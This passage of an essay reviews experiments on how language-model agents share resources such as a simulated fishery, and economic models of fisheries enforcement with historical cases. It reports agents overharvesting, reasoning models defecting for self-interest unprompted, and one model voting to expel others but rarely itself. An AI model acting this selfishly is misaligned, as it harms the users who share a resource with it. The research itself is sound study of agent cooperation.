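$$\frac{600}{N}>50+\frac{50}{N},\qquad\text{that is, when } N<11.$$

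With five agents, an agent catches 120 tons through restraint and 60 through the grab. An agent that cared only about its own catch, and trusted the others, would therefore have held back until near the end. With twenty agents, as in the bay, it catches 30 tons through restraint and 52.5 through the grab. GovSim is an easy test because a greedy agent and a good steward would mostly act the same way, yet the 2024 models still failed it.

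The agents failed partly because they couldn't do the calculations. Piatti and colleagues tested the models separately on skills such as predicting regrowth and working out the sustainable catch, and the models with higher scores kept the resource going for longer. Talking also helped, as agents from the four best models overused the resource by about 22% more without the monthly discussion.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. This made the resource last four months longer on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable catch, which many of the models could not calculate, so the sentence may have helped more by supplying that number than by prompting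 moral reasoning.

Cooperation was also easy to disrupt. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

### Newer models and harder games

More recent models usually pass the easy test. In a similar game from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents share a pool of \$120 for twelve rounds. Five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, kept the pool going in every run.

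Borah then made one agent a king, who sees what the others have taken and may take everything that remains. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero, and its pools lasted less than four rounds on average. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 73%, and by 87% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. In separate tests, the six main models calculated regrowth almost perfectly and chose the sustainable strategy over the quick one more than 90% of the time, so ignorance can't explain the drop. The two models that Borah retested behaved the same when neutral letters replaced "king" and "peasant", so the labels don't explain it either. Capability didn't predict restraint, as the older GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run with an honest king.

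The game comes from a 2011 experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Borah reports that human kings took \$18.16 on average when the money started in a common pool, but only 63 cents when it started in the players' own accounts. The possible payoffs were the same in both versions, so people's sense of who owned the money evidently restrained them.

Scarcity creates conflict between agents even when they have equal power. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) reused the GovSim fishery and let five agents write their own laws. The agents wrote each law as a short computer program, tested it and held a majority vote on it. Every agent needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the simulation. Rehm tried eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

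When the lake could feed everyone, self-government raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but that difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In another version, the lake shrank until it could support only four agents. No community without laws avoided starvation in that version, and only 2.5% of those with laws did.

The agents identified expelling a member as the way to save the group, and they often proposed laws to do it. But when the ballot showed who would have to go, only 1.6% of these proposals passed. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the law turned out to remove another agent, but 3% of the time when it turned out to remove Qwen itself. Fishery managers face a milder form of this problem when better gear means a fleet of twenty boats has to shrink to ten.

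Extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it acts, raised the success rate under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, but in every successful run the agents had removed at least one member of their group. Starting with a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate by the same amount, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs with the reserve.

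### Models that reason before they choose

Other experiments suggest that reasoning makes models more selfish. These mostly use public-goods games, in which players pay into a common fund instead of drawing on a common stock. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played for fifteen rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in the fund, which grew by 60% before the agents shared it equally. If all seven used the same fund, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent who gave it. Agents could also join a group that let members pay to reward or punish one another.

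Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the 2006 experiment the game is based on. The other models without extended reasoning gave about 14 or 15. Reasoning models gave less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini on its highest setting. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, which the models without extended reasoning never did.

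But the o3-mini results point the other way. The model gave 9.3 tokens with low reasoning effort, 11.1 with medium and 12.6 with high. The last figure comes from a single run, so the trend is weak evidence, but it suggests that the models differ for reasons other than how long they think. Companies train reasoning models largely on problems with a correct answer, and a public-goods game closely resembles such a problem.

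*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies in a single-round game. Four players each decide whether to pay into a fund that doubles before they share it. The table shows how often each model paid in 100 trials.

| Company | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
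| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Same model, thinking switched on: 93% |

A player gets back only half of what it contributes, so it earns the most by keeping everything. Most of the reasoning models identified this strategy and followed it. Claude's choices hardly changed with extended reasoning, so such reasoning doesn't have to produce selfish choices.

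Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o break its decision into fifteen steps, which cut its cooperation rate from 96% to 33%. In one example, GPT-4o had drafted the steps itself, and the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though nobody had told it to play selfishly. Once it had adopted that goal, careful reasoning led it to the selfish answer.

They then had groups of four play ten rounds, telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain. All-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents it played with. A user who compared agents only within their own group would have good reason to prefer o1, even though each o1 agent lowered its group's earnings.

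Later results are mixed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to optimise for the short term, but return favours again when the prompt stresses the long term. Switching off reasoning doesn't reliably lead to cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout without explicit reasoning cooperated anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time, depending on how many past rounds it could see.

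Even a high rate of cooperation may be little more than habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect a total of 120. If the group fell short, they all lost their savings with probability $p$. If everyone paid a fair share of 20 units, each kept the other 20 for certain. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep $40(1-p)$, so the group gained from paying only when $p$ was above one half.

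Of the five recent models tested, four paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four also paid when there was no risk. Several could identify which choice earned more at a given risk but barely changed what they paid. Paying a steady share is useful when the risk is high. But crews sometimes need to cut their catch sharply after a bad spawning year to protect a cod stock, and agents that always take an even split of last year's quota would not protect it.

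### What intelligence does for people

People with higher measured intelligence tend to cooperate more when they interact repeatedly with the same players. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos split participants into two groups by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After every round, there was a three-in-four chance of another with the same partner. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose to nearly 100% among the high scorers and declined among the low scorers.

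When the researchers made another round less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared. The high scorers therefore cooperated when future rounds were valuable enough to justify it, not simply because they were kinder.

Garett Jones found a similar pattern in 2008, when he compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average admission-test score. Universities differ in many other ways, so the experiment by Proto and colleagues is better evidence.

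Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper in which David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided quickly gave more to a common fund. Rand's team concluded that people are generous by instinct and become selfish when they reflect. That conclusion is in doubt because researchers at 21 laboratories repeated one of the time-pressure experiments in 2017 and found almost no effect when they counted every participant.

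The human and AI results conflict less than they seem to. In a one-round game, a clever player who wants points will keep them, because there are no later rounds to consider. In a repeated game between two people, a player does better if they can foresee that cheating now will lose them more later. The twenty fishing crews also meet season after season, which favours the optimistic reading. But a crew can't punish only the cheat, as a player in a pair can, because fishing harder in response also hurts the eighteen honest crews.

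### A learned rule for sharing out a resource

AI could also manage a resource on behalf of its users. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a manager hands out resources from a common pool. Each player can keep what they receive or return it with interest. The more they return, the more the manager can hand out later.

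The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then trained an AI manager on these imitations and tested it with real people. The manager adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. People ended up with a larger surplus than under the simpler rules the researchers tried, including one that shared resources unconditionally.

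The graduated penalty resembles those in the long-lived villages Ostrom studied, and an algorithm found it by trial and error. However, players in this game can take only what the manager gives them. In the bay, that would require a harbourmaster who controlled every boat. The experiment supports the view that AI can find better rules for a resource that someone already controls, but nobody has that control over most open-access resources.

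### From small games to real resources

How people behave in simple games is some guide to how they treat real resources. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found in 2011 that Brazilian shrimp catchers who were more cooperative in an experiment also used traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues found in 2010 that Ethiopian forests were in better condition where more of the users were willing to cooperate if others did. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI agents until the agents have managed real fisheries or forests for some years.

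Real agents would also act for owners, who choose the goal and can replace an agent that earns too little. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more.

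The result depended heavily on how many agents shared a resource. On a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%), common pools with four agents reached 91%, while those with 64 reached only 15%. As in Hardin's argument, this is because each agent in a larger group bears less of the damage it causes. Some groups of four also consisted entirely of cooperators and did so well that others copied them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators by chance.

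Huynh and colleagues' results only seem to show the opposite, because they enlarged the population but kept the groups at six. When they simulated copying within a single group of six, the model that contributed least won. In a larger population that still played in groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk. That population was more like many villages with a pasture each than one village with a huge pasture. The atmosphere is like the one huge pasture, because everyone shares it.

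Willis and colleagues left out much of what Ostrom found important. Their agents can't talk, build a reputation or punish anyone, and can choose only between restrained and intensive harvesting. Real owners could also use AI to negotiate a harvest limit before they compete. The 15% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a fishery with a working association, though it is a fair warning about anonymous users without institutions.

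We also can't learn much about the most capable models from these experiments, because most of the recent ones used small, cheap models. But if an owner tells a stronger model to maximise this year's catch, there is no obvious reason it would leave more fish in the water. The owner's stake in the future matters more than the model's capability. By Hardin's arithmetic, a company that owns one of twenty boats bears 5% of the future loss from catching an extra tonne, while a company that owns ten of them bears half.

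Unequal power can therefore help protect a shared resource when the more powerful party has an equally large stake in it. Borah's king can take the whole pool, but each round he receives only a quarter of whatever he leaves, so his stake is no larger than each peasant's. A foreign fleet with advanced fish-finding AI and a licence for one season is in a similar position. A company that holds a lasting share of the quota has a reason to use the same AI to keep the stock healthy.

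## When technology weakens rules and when it brings them about

A company with a lasting share of the quota will look after the cod only if the bay has a quota and someone enforces it. Many optimists expect this to happen. They argue that better boats make overfishing more damaging, so people gain more by stopping it and eventually agree on rules. Economists worked out the theory behind this argument long before the AI boom. The theory supports the optimists up to a point, but it also gives conditions under which better technology makes a working rule impossible to enforce.

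### Rules that pay for themselves

The economist Harold Demsetz gave the classic version of the argument in *The Emergence of Property Rights* in 1967. Dividing up a shared resource and defending the shares costs something, so people leave it undivided while the harm from overuse is small. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* quotes his rule that property rights develop "when the gains of internalization become larger than the cost of internalization". Internalising a harm means making whoever causes it bear it.

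His main example is the fur trade around Quebec. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock had found that private hunting territories among the Montagnais people were closely linked, in time and place, to the commercial fur trade. As long as families hunted beaver for their own use, overhunting did little damage. When traders began to buy furs, people hunted more, and dividing up the forest became worthwhile.

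Demsetz explains why people come to want rules but says much less about whether they can enforce them. A new technology can make a rule both more valuable and harder to enforce. If boats become four times as productive, a catch limit prevents more damage than before, but each crew can also do more damage by ignoring it.

### A licence worth keeping

*Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) models this contest. A government manages a fish stock, forest or aquifer within one country. It gives $n$ people the right to use the resource, but limits each to a share $l$ of their working time. They spend the rest earning the outside wage. Some may cheat by harvesting full time. Inspectors catch a cheat at the rate $\rho$, so cheating lasts $1/\rho$ years on average before it is caught. Anyone caught loses access for good.

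Let $R$ be the resource rent from a full year of fishing. An honest crew earns $lR$ a year more than it would ashore, and a cheat gains a further $(1-l)R$. A cheat who loses the licence gives up $lR$ a year from then on. People care less about later years because they are impatient, at a rate $\delta$, and because they may die, at a rate $\theta$, so the licence is worth $lR/(\delta+\theta)$ today. A crew stays honest if

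$$\rho\,\frac{lR}{\delta+\theta}\ \ge\ (1-l)R,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad l\ \ge\ \frac{\delta+\theta}{\delta+\theta+\rho}.$$

The manager therefore has to allow enough fishing to make the licence worth keeping. A crew with only a few legal days has little to lose by breaking the limit and nearly a whole year's fishing to gain.

$R$ cancels out because a more profitable fishery raises the reward for cheating and the value of the licence in the same proportion. After three doublings in the earlier example, a crew kept seven eighths of the price of each illegal tonne as profit. In this model, that temptation alone would not defeat a manager who can revoke licences. Better boats defeat the manager instead by catching more fish in the time the manager has to allow.

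Copeland and Taylor measure overcapacity as $V=an/r$, which compares the harvesting power of all $n$ users with the amount that would eventually wipe out the stock. At $V=2$, half the users could do so by fishing full time. If everyone keeps to the share $l$, the stock settles at

$$\frac{s}{K}=1-Vl.$$

Enforcement power, $\Phi$, is defined as one divided by the lowest enforceable share of users' time. A manager with an enforcement power of 10 can limit users to a tenth of their time.

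### Better boats with the same inspectors

Suppose 200 crews hold licences in the bay, and 100 of the original boats fishing full time would eventually wipe out the cod, so $V=2$. Let $\delta+\theta$ be 0.1 and $\rho$ be 0.9, which means that inspectors take about 13 months to catch a cheat. The lowest enforceable share is then a tenth. If all 200 crews fish a tenth of the year, they do as much fishing as 20 full-time boats, and the stock settles at $0.8K$.

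At the original fish price, open access also leaves $0.8K$, so a limit achieves nothing. If the price doubles, open access halves the stock to $0.4K$, but the manager can still hold it at $0.8K$ because the price doesn't affect the lowest enforceable share. This illustrates Demsetz's argument, since a rule that made no difference becomes worth having as fish become more valuable.

The table shows what happens if boats then improve while the higher price, the outside wage and the inspectors stay the same. The last column gives the stock that would earn the highest yearly rent if the manager had perfect control.

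| Harvesting productivity | $V$ | Stock under open access | Highest stock the manager can hold | Best stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 | 0.4K | 0.8K | 0.7K |
| 2× | 4 | 0.2K | 0.6K | 0.6K |
| 4× | 8 | 0.1K | 0.2K | 0.55K |
| 5× | 10 | 0.08K | no better than open access | 0.54K |

The manager has full control at first and can still barely reach the best stock after productivity doubles. After a second doubling, the manager would like to keep the stock at $0.55K$ but can hold it only at $0.2K$. Management fails completely before productivity has risen fivefold, and beyond that point no fish price would restore it.

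To return to $0.8K$ with boats that are four times as productive, the manager would have to cut each crew's time from a tenth of the year to a fortieth, or about nine days. With the old inspectors, a crew would then gain more than four times as much from cheating as it could expect to lose. The nine-day limit would hold only if $\rho$ rose to 3.9, so that inspectors caught cheats after about three months instead of 13. The manager could also buy out 150 of the 200 licences, which would bring $V$ back to 2, provided the crews who sold their licences didn't return as poachers.

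Higher earnings ashore help protect the fish stock under open access, but they make management harder to sustain. If wages rise as fast as harvesting productivity, the stock never falls below $0.4K$ under open access. But a licence also becomes less valuable relative to a job ashore, so management fails once productivity has tripled.

### Hardin, Ostrom and Clark economies

Copeland and Taylor use the ratio of overcapacity to enforcement power to sort economies into three types.

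- In a *Hardin economy*, $V$ is at least as large as $\Phi$. Even the least fishing that the manager has to allow would wipe out the stock if it continued, so the resource ends up in open access at any price.
- In an *Ostrom economy*, the manager can do better than open access if the resource is valuable enough, but can never reach the best stock.
- In a *Clark economy*, named after the mathematician Colin Clark, the manager can reach the best stock once the price is high enough.

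If the manager cares as much about future catches as present ones, the best stock is never below $0.5K$, so the fishery is a Clark economy only if $V$ is less than half of $\Phi$. With an enforcement power $\Phi$ of 10, the bay is a Clark economy when $V$ is below 5 and an Ostrom economy when $V$ is between 5 and 10. Better boats can therefore turn a well-managed fishery into a hopeless one even if its government stays as honest and competent.

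The working paper behind the article, *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2004), gives an example in which a fifth of the potential users could wipe out the resource. The users expect to live another 40 years and discount the future by 10% a year. This is a Hardin economy if catching a cheat takes more than two years on average. If the manager is perfectly patient, it becomes a Clark economy when the average falls below about 11 months.

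Some resources are much easier to protect from cheats than others. Copeland and Taylor compare two shellfish off the west coast of Canada, abalone and geoduck, a large burrowing clam. In the late 1970s, export demand and better harvesting methods put both under pressure, and the government gave fishers individual quotas for both. The abalone fishery collapsed and closed in 1990, while the geoduck fishery did well. Abalone live in shallow water along remote shores, where poachers can easily reach them. Geoducks live as deep as 300 feet, and poachers would have trouble hiding the divers, air hoses and high-pressure water jets needed to harvest them. The geoduck industry also paid for much of its own monitoring.

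### How technology creates the need for rules

A fishery with primitive boats may not need a manager. If $V$ is below 1, everyone can fish all year without wiping out the stock, and it may be best to let them. Copeland and Taylor argue that better boats made this impossible in many places and so prompted modern fisheries regulation. In Indonesia, for example, about 1% of fishing boats had a motor in 1960, but by 2002 the country had more than 5,000 vessels of industrial size. New Zealand and Iceland adopted individual quotas from the mid-1980s.

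The optimists are therefore right that technology can bring rules about. But if $a$ keeps rising after the rules are in place, it eventually exceeds what the manager can control. Copeland and Taylor conclude that management lasts only if monitoring improves as fast as harvesting, or possibly faster. In the bay, quadrupling $a$ required $\rho$ to rise from 0.9 to 3.9, slightly more than fourfold.

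If inspections stay the same, management in the bay fails by the time productivity has risen fivefold. That rise takes about 81 years at 2% a year, the average that Palomares and Pauly found for fishing fleets, and about six years at 30% a year. If inspections also improve, so that $\rho$ grows by 10% a year, the manager gains only about three more years in the faster case and still loses control within a decade.

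### When everything improves equally

AI might speed up fishing, work ashore and inspection by the same proportion. Copeland and Taylor consider this case in their working paper and conclude in the abstract that "neutral technological progress works to undermine the efficacy of property rights institutions". They prove a narrower result. Equal progress turns more economies into Hardin economies, but it eventually turns a given economy into one only if $V$ started above $\rho/(\delta+\theta)$.

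Equal progress ruins fisheries where enforcement is poor but does little harm where it is already good. In the bay, $V$ starts at 2 and $\rho/(\delta+\theta)$ at 9, and the highest stock the manager can hold falls only from $0.8K$ to about $0.78K$, however far equal progress goes. If inspectors had started out needing almost seven years to catch a cheat, with $\rho$ at 0.15, the manager could have held only $0.2K$ at first, and doubling everything would have made even that impossible.

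This is because faster inspection has diminishing returns, while faster harvesting doesn't. If cheats already stay hidden for years, doubling $\rho$ doesn't halve the share of time crews must have, because their impatience stays the same. But doubling $a$ always doubles how much they can catch in that time.

Copeland and Taylor also let the government choose how many inspectors to hire. Suppose it can afford enough to catch a cheat in two years, so that $\rho$ is 0.5 and enforcement power is 6. At $V=2$, the manager could then hold the stock at up to two thirds of $K$. At $V=8$, the inspectors would achieve nothing, because overcapacity exceeds enforcement power. The first inspectors in an overcrowded fishery are wasted unless many more follow, so a government that can't afford the rest may sensibly hire none. AI monitoring could therefore rescue the worst-managed fisheries if it improved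 enforcement a lot, but a small improvement could be worthless there.

### Fewer fishers and cheaper rules

Technology could also help by reducing the number of people a manager has to watch. In *Nature's decline and recovery*, Riekhof and Noack (2024) model people choosing between harvesting a resource and working in manufacturing, with productivity growing equally fast in both. At first everyone harvests, and better tools deplete the stock. Eventually harvesting pays no better than factory work, and people start to leave. Under open access, the stock then stays low because each remaining harvester catches more, but the number of harvesters keeps falling.

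The regulator in their model has fixed costs, such as surveys of the stock, plus a cost for each licensed user and for each person who would harvest if there were no rules. As people leave, the costs that depend on their number fall, while the benefit of regulation stays about the same. Once the benefit exceeds the total cost, the regulator steps in and the stock recovers.

At the doubled fish price, open access supports sixty boats in the bay. With perfect control, thirty boats would fish a stock of $0.7K$. If they land cod worth \$21 million a year and each boat and crew could earn \$400,000 elsewhere, the rent is \$9 million, and open access wastes all of it. If control costs \$200,000 for each of the sixty boats that would otherwise fish, the total is \$12 million, so regulation isn't worth it. If productivity then doubles both at sea and ashore, open access supports only thirty boats,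 and control costs \$6 million. The rent is still \$9 million, so regulation is worthwhile.

Riekhof and Noack conclude that a period of overuse can be efficient, because enforcing a limit would cost more than it saved until enforcement costs fell. In their simulations, if a regulator manages the stock from the start as if regulation cost nothing, society is initially worse off than under open access. They point out that this analysis counts fish only as a product to sell. If people also value a healthy sea, earlier regulation may be justified.

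Faster growth brings the recovery forward. Productivity takes 28 years to double at 2.5% a year, the rate in the illustrative simulations, but less than three years at 30%. If AI raised productivity equally everywhere, it could shorten the period of overuse from decades to a few years, leaving little time for a stock of cod to collapse. This part of the theory is a good argument for optimism about AI.

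But the argument depends on what inspectors earn. Riekhof and Noack keep the cost of controlling each user constant while incomes grow. If most of that cost is inspectors' wages, it should rise too. In the bay, controlling a boat would then cost \$400,000 after the doubling, and controlling thirty boats would again cost \$12 million. Regulation would never become worthwhile. Riekhof and Noack say that they leave out technical progress in enforcement, but the cost can stay constant while wages rise only if each inspector gets more done. The recovery in their model therefore also depends on inspection becoming more productive.

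### What the fisheries data show

Riekhof and Noack compare the model with data on 5,846 fish stocks in 151 countries from 1960 to 2012. They measure fishing pressure as the share of a stock that people catch each year, relative to the share that would give the maximum sustainable yield. Pressure rises with national income and then falls, as in the environmental Kuznets curve. It peaks at an income between \$7,200 and \$16,100 per person in 2015 dollars, depending on which differences between countries, years and stocks they adjust for. In a smaller set of stocks with formal scientific assessments, it peaks at about \$4,300, but most of these stocks are in rich countries, and governments tended to regulate them early.

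The pattern is real but weak, since income explains less than 1% of the variation in fishing pressure. A government can't expect a particular stock to recover just because the country has become richer. For many stocks, nobody has measured the number of fish directly, so the data rely on estimates from past catches.

Other figures fit the proposed mechanism better. Richer countries have fewer fishers per thousand people. Countries that spent more on management per fisher between 2003 and 2012 also tended to reduce the number of stocks they overfished. Managing a fishery often costs 10 to 25% of the value of the catch, so cost could plausibly explain why governments delay regulation. However, none of this shows that governments started to regulate because the number of fishers had fallen. Rules can also reduce the number of fishers, and richer countries may have better governments.

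Some stocks in the model never recover. Collapse is more likely if a stock grows slowly, nobody is responsible for managing it, regulation has high fixed costs, or harvesters have no attractive work to move to. Slow-growing stocks need stricter limits, but nothing in the model makes regulators act sooner to protect them. Under open access, a stock falls towards zero if harvesting productivity keeps growing faster than manufacturing productivity, or if the price of the catch keeps growing faster than the price of manufactured goods.

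### Harvesters without crews

With automation, progress no longer means fewer harvesters. In both models, a fixed number of people do all the harvesting, and they could do other work instead. With autonomous boats, the limit is how many boats companies can build. If 2,000 cheap autonomous boats with equal rights to fish replaced the 200 licensed crews, $V$ would rise from 2 to 20 even if each boat caught no more than a crew did before. To hold the stock at $0.8K$, inspectors would then have to catch a cheat within about five weeks.

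Automation would probably make regulation easier if it concentrated ownership of the fleet, and harder if it let anyone with a little money send out a boat. If four companies ran all the boats, a regulator would only have to inspect and negotiate with those four. Riekhof and Noack suggest that a small group of users might even form a cartel and ask the government for limits to protect its income.

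The prospect of automation could weaken the rules before any autonomous boats arrive. A licence deters cheating only if its owner expects to use it for a long time. Suppose crews believe that machines have a one-in-five chance each year of putting them out of business. In the formula, this acts like a higher death rate, raising $\delta+\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest enforceable share then rises from a tenth to a quarter, and the highest stock the manager can hold falls from $0.8K$ to $0.5K$.

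A company doesn't die of old age, but it can be very impatient if other investments pay well. At the 59% yearly return from Binder's growth model, used in the earlier boat example, companies would need to fish about 40% of the year for honesty to be worthwhile. In the bay at its doubled price, they would fish less than that under open access, so the limit would collapse. High returns elsewhere may still keep boats off the water, as in that example, but they also weaken the threat of losing a licence.

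Besides revoking a cheat's licence, governments can threaten a fine. Copeland and Taylor consider one that takes part of the cheat's future earnings outside the fishery. It allows stricter limits, but it deters less as the rent from fishing grows relative to those earnings. Large companies with factories and bank accounts would have plenty to lose, but the owner of one cheap boat registered abroad under another name might not.

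### Regulators with other aims

Both models assume that the regulator wants to make people as well off as possible. Riekhof and Noack argue that this assumption matters less than it seems, because a regulator who kept the entire rent would still choose the number of boats that made the rent largest. They also cite evidence that fishers with secure rights manage stocks cautiously when they control the regulator. But they concede that an official who only enforces the rules could profit by letting in extra boats and taking a share of their earnings.

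In Copeland and Taylor's model, a more profitable fishery doesn't encourage cheating, because the licence a cheat could lose becomes more valuable along with the illegal catch. Bribery also upsets this balance, since a crew that pays the inspector keeps both. The more AI raises the fishery's profits, the larger the bribe a crew can afford.

New property rights can also benefit whoever has the power to take them. *A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2026) studies how people turn open or communal land into private property. If private farms are not much more productive than shared land, each enclosure pushes workers onto the remaining shared land. The crowding lowers what they can earn there, which makes them cheaper to hire and further enclosure more profitable. People can then race to claim land, spending more on it than society gains from enclosing it. If private farms are far more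 productive, they draw workers away from the shared land and wages rise. Owners don't benefit from those higher wages, so they may enclose too little.

Baker and Conning find that making land claims cheaper can do harm when existing users cannot resist or demand compensation. It can lead to what they call a raid, in which people enclose land and take its value without paying those they displace. They also find that a well-governed commons can attract raids, because good management makes it worth seizing. AI that made it cheap to survey and guard a resource could help a village protect its forest, or help a company seize it. Demsetz's rule would predict new property rights whether the village kept the forest or lost it.

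### Beyond one government's reach

Copeland and Taylor study a resource within one country because their manager has to be able to take away a cheat's access, and often nobody can do that when countries share a resource. If $\rho$ is zero, the lowest enforceable share is all of a user's time, and the resource is in open access regardless of the treaty. The tuna organisations show that governments can do better by agreement, but they need some way to detect and punish cheating.

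Shared benefits also change the calculation in Riekhof and Noack's model. Suppose three countries border the bay and would split the \$9 million rent equally. Once the number of boats has halved, regulation costs \$6 million, so it is worthwhile for the three together. No country would pay for it alone, because each would gain only \$3 million. They would have to agree on how to divide the cost, and neither model includes the time this takes.

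### Change within a few years

The models describe where a fishery settles once everyone has adjusted. Riekhof and Noack assume that fish stocks adjust faster than technology, which is reasonable for the past. The average fishing vessel in their data is 28 years old in Europe and 38 in South America, while they estimate that fish in exploited stocks average about three years old. If software updates doubled harvesting productivity every few years, technology would change at least as fast as fish stocks could. The assumption fails even without AI for aquifers that need centuries to refill.

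Copeland and Taylor leave the transition from one kind of management to another for later work, but their condition for honesty implies that fishing is harder to limit when the stock is declining. If crews expect their licences to lose value as the stock declines, the threat of losing them deters less, so the manager has to allow more fishing than in a stable fishery. Crews that expected their licences to gain value would be easier to control, which is a reason to introduce limits before the decline begins.

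In Riekhof and Noack's model, the regulator acts as soon as regulation is worthwhile. If harvesting productivity grew 30% a year and rules became worthwhile in the third year, but the government needed fifteen years to pass them, productivity would have risen more than 50-fold by then.

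## How quickly institutions have adapted to new pressure on resources

The fifteen-year delay in that example is an assumption, but we can check it roughly against past cases. For some shared resources, we know approximately when pressure rose, when people recognised the harm, when a binding rule took effect and when the resource began to recover.

| Resource | Pressure rose | Harm recognised | Binding rule took effect | Recovery began | Years from recognition to rule |
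|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | about 1960 | 1974 | 1989 | about 2000 | 15 |
| Cod off Newfoundland | mid-1950s | 1977 | 1992 | about 2005 | 15 |
| Wildlife of the high seas | about 1970 | 2004 | 2026 | too early to tell | 22 |
| Antarctic blue whales | 1925 | 1931 | 1966 | early 1970s | 35 |
| Groundwater in California's San Joaquin Valley | 1920s | about 1955 | 2015 | not yet | 60 |

The median delay between recognition of a problem and a rule to address it is 22 years. Measured from the rise in pressure, it is about 40 years. The dates involve judgement. A problem counts as recognised once leading scientists or governments have publicly identified it, though local people had often noticed it earlier. The table leaves out rules too weak to matter, such as the first whaling quotas.

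Five famous cases are a biased sample. They leave out resources that nobody ever regulated, because those have no date of regulation to record, and this makes the delays look too short. The delays may also look too long, since problems that officials fixed quickly and quietly rarely become famous.

### Whales, wells and the high seas

In the Antarctic, better ships let whalers avoid an existing rule. Britain controlled the harbours of South Georgia and limited whaling there by licensing the stations where crews cut up their catch. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern let crews process whales at sea, where they needed no British licence. In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed nearly 30,000 blue whales. Governments signed a convention in 1931, but it set no limit on the total catch.

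The International Whaling Commission, which governments agreed to create in 1946, set its quota in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. A blue whale gave a crew the most oil for one chase, so whalers kept hunting the species that most needed protection. The commission fully protected blue whales in 1966, but Soviet crews kept killing them illegally for several years. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the number of Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 240,000 to a few hundred by the early 1970s.

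San Joaquin Valley farmers began pumping heavily in the 1920s, when electric pumps made deep wells affordable. By the 1970s, the ground had sunk almost nine metres in places. California still left most groundwater unregulated until 2014, when a severe drought prompted the legislature to act. The law took effect in January 2015 and gives the worst-affected basins until 2040 to stop overpumping. Regulating groundwater doesn't always take this long. Near Los Angeles, the city of Pasadena sued the other users of the Raymond Basin in 1937, and a court approved a binding limit in 1944. That case, which Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons*, involved only about thirty main users, and a judge could bind all of them.

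The high seas, which lie outside any country's waters, have far more users and no such judge. The UN set up a working group on their wildlife in 2004. Governments spent 13 years discussing whether to negotiate a treaty, five years negotiating it, and more than two years collecting the 60 ratifications it needed. The treaty came into force in January 2026. It lets its members create protected areas but leaves fishing quotas to the regional organisations that already set them.

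### Why ozone was quick and cod was late

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989.

By this count, governments took 15 years to control CFCs and 15 to close the cod fishery, a delay that ruined the fishery but not the ozone layer. The world had lost only a few per cent of its ozone by 1989, though far more over Antarctica each spring, while the cod had declined by more than 90% by 1992. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) cites an estimate that industrial fishing typically removed 80% of large predatory fish within 15 years. Tuna scientists disputed that estimate because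 it relied on catch rates from long lines, which can exaggerate a decline.

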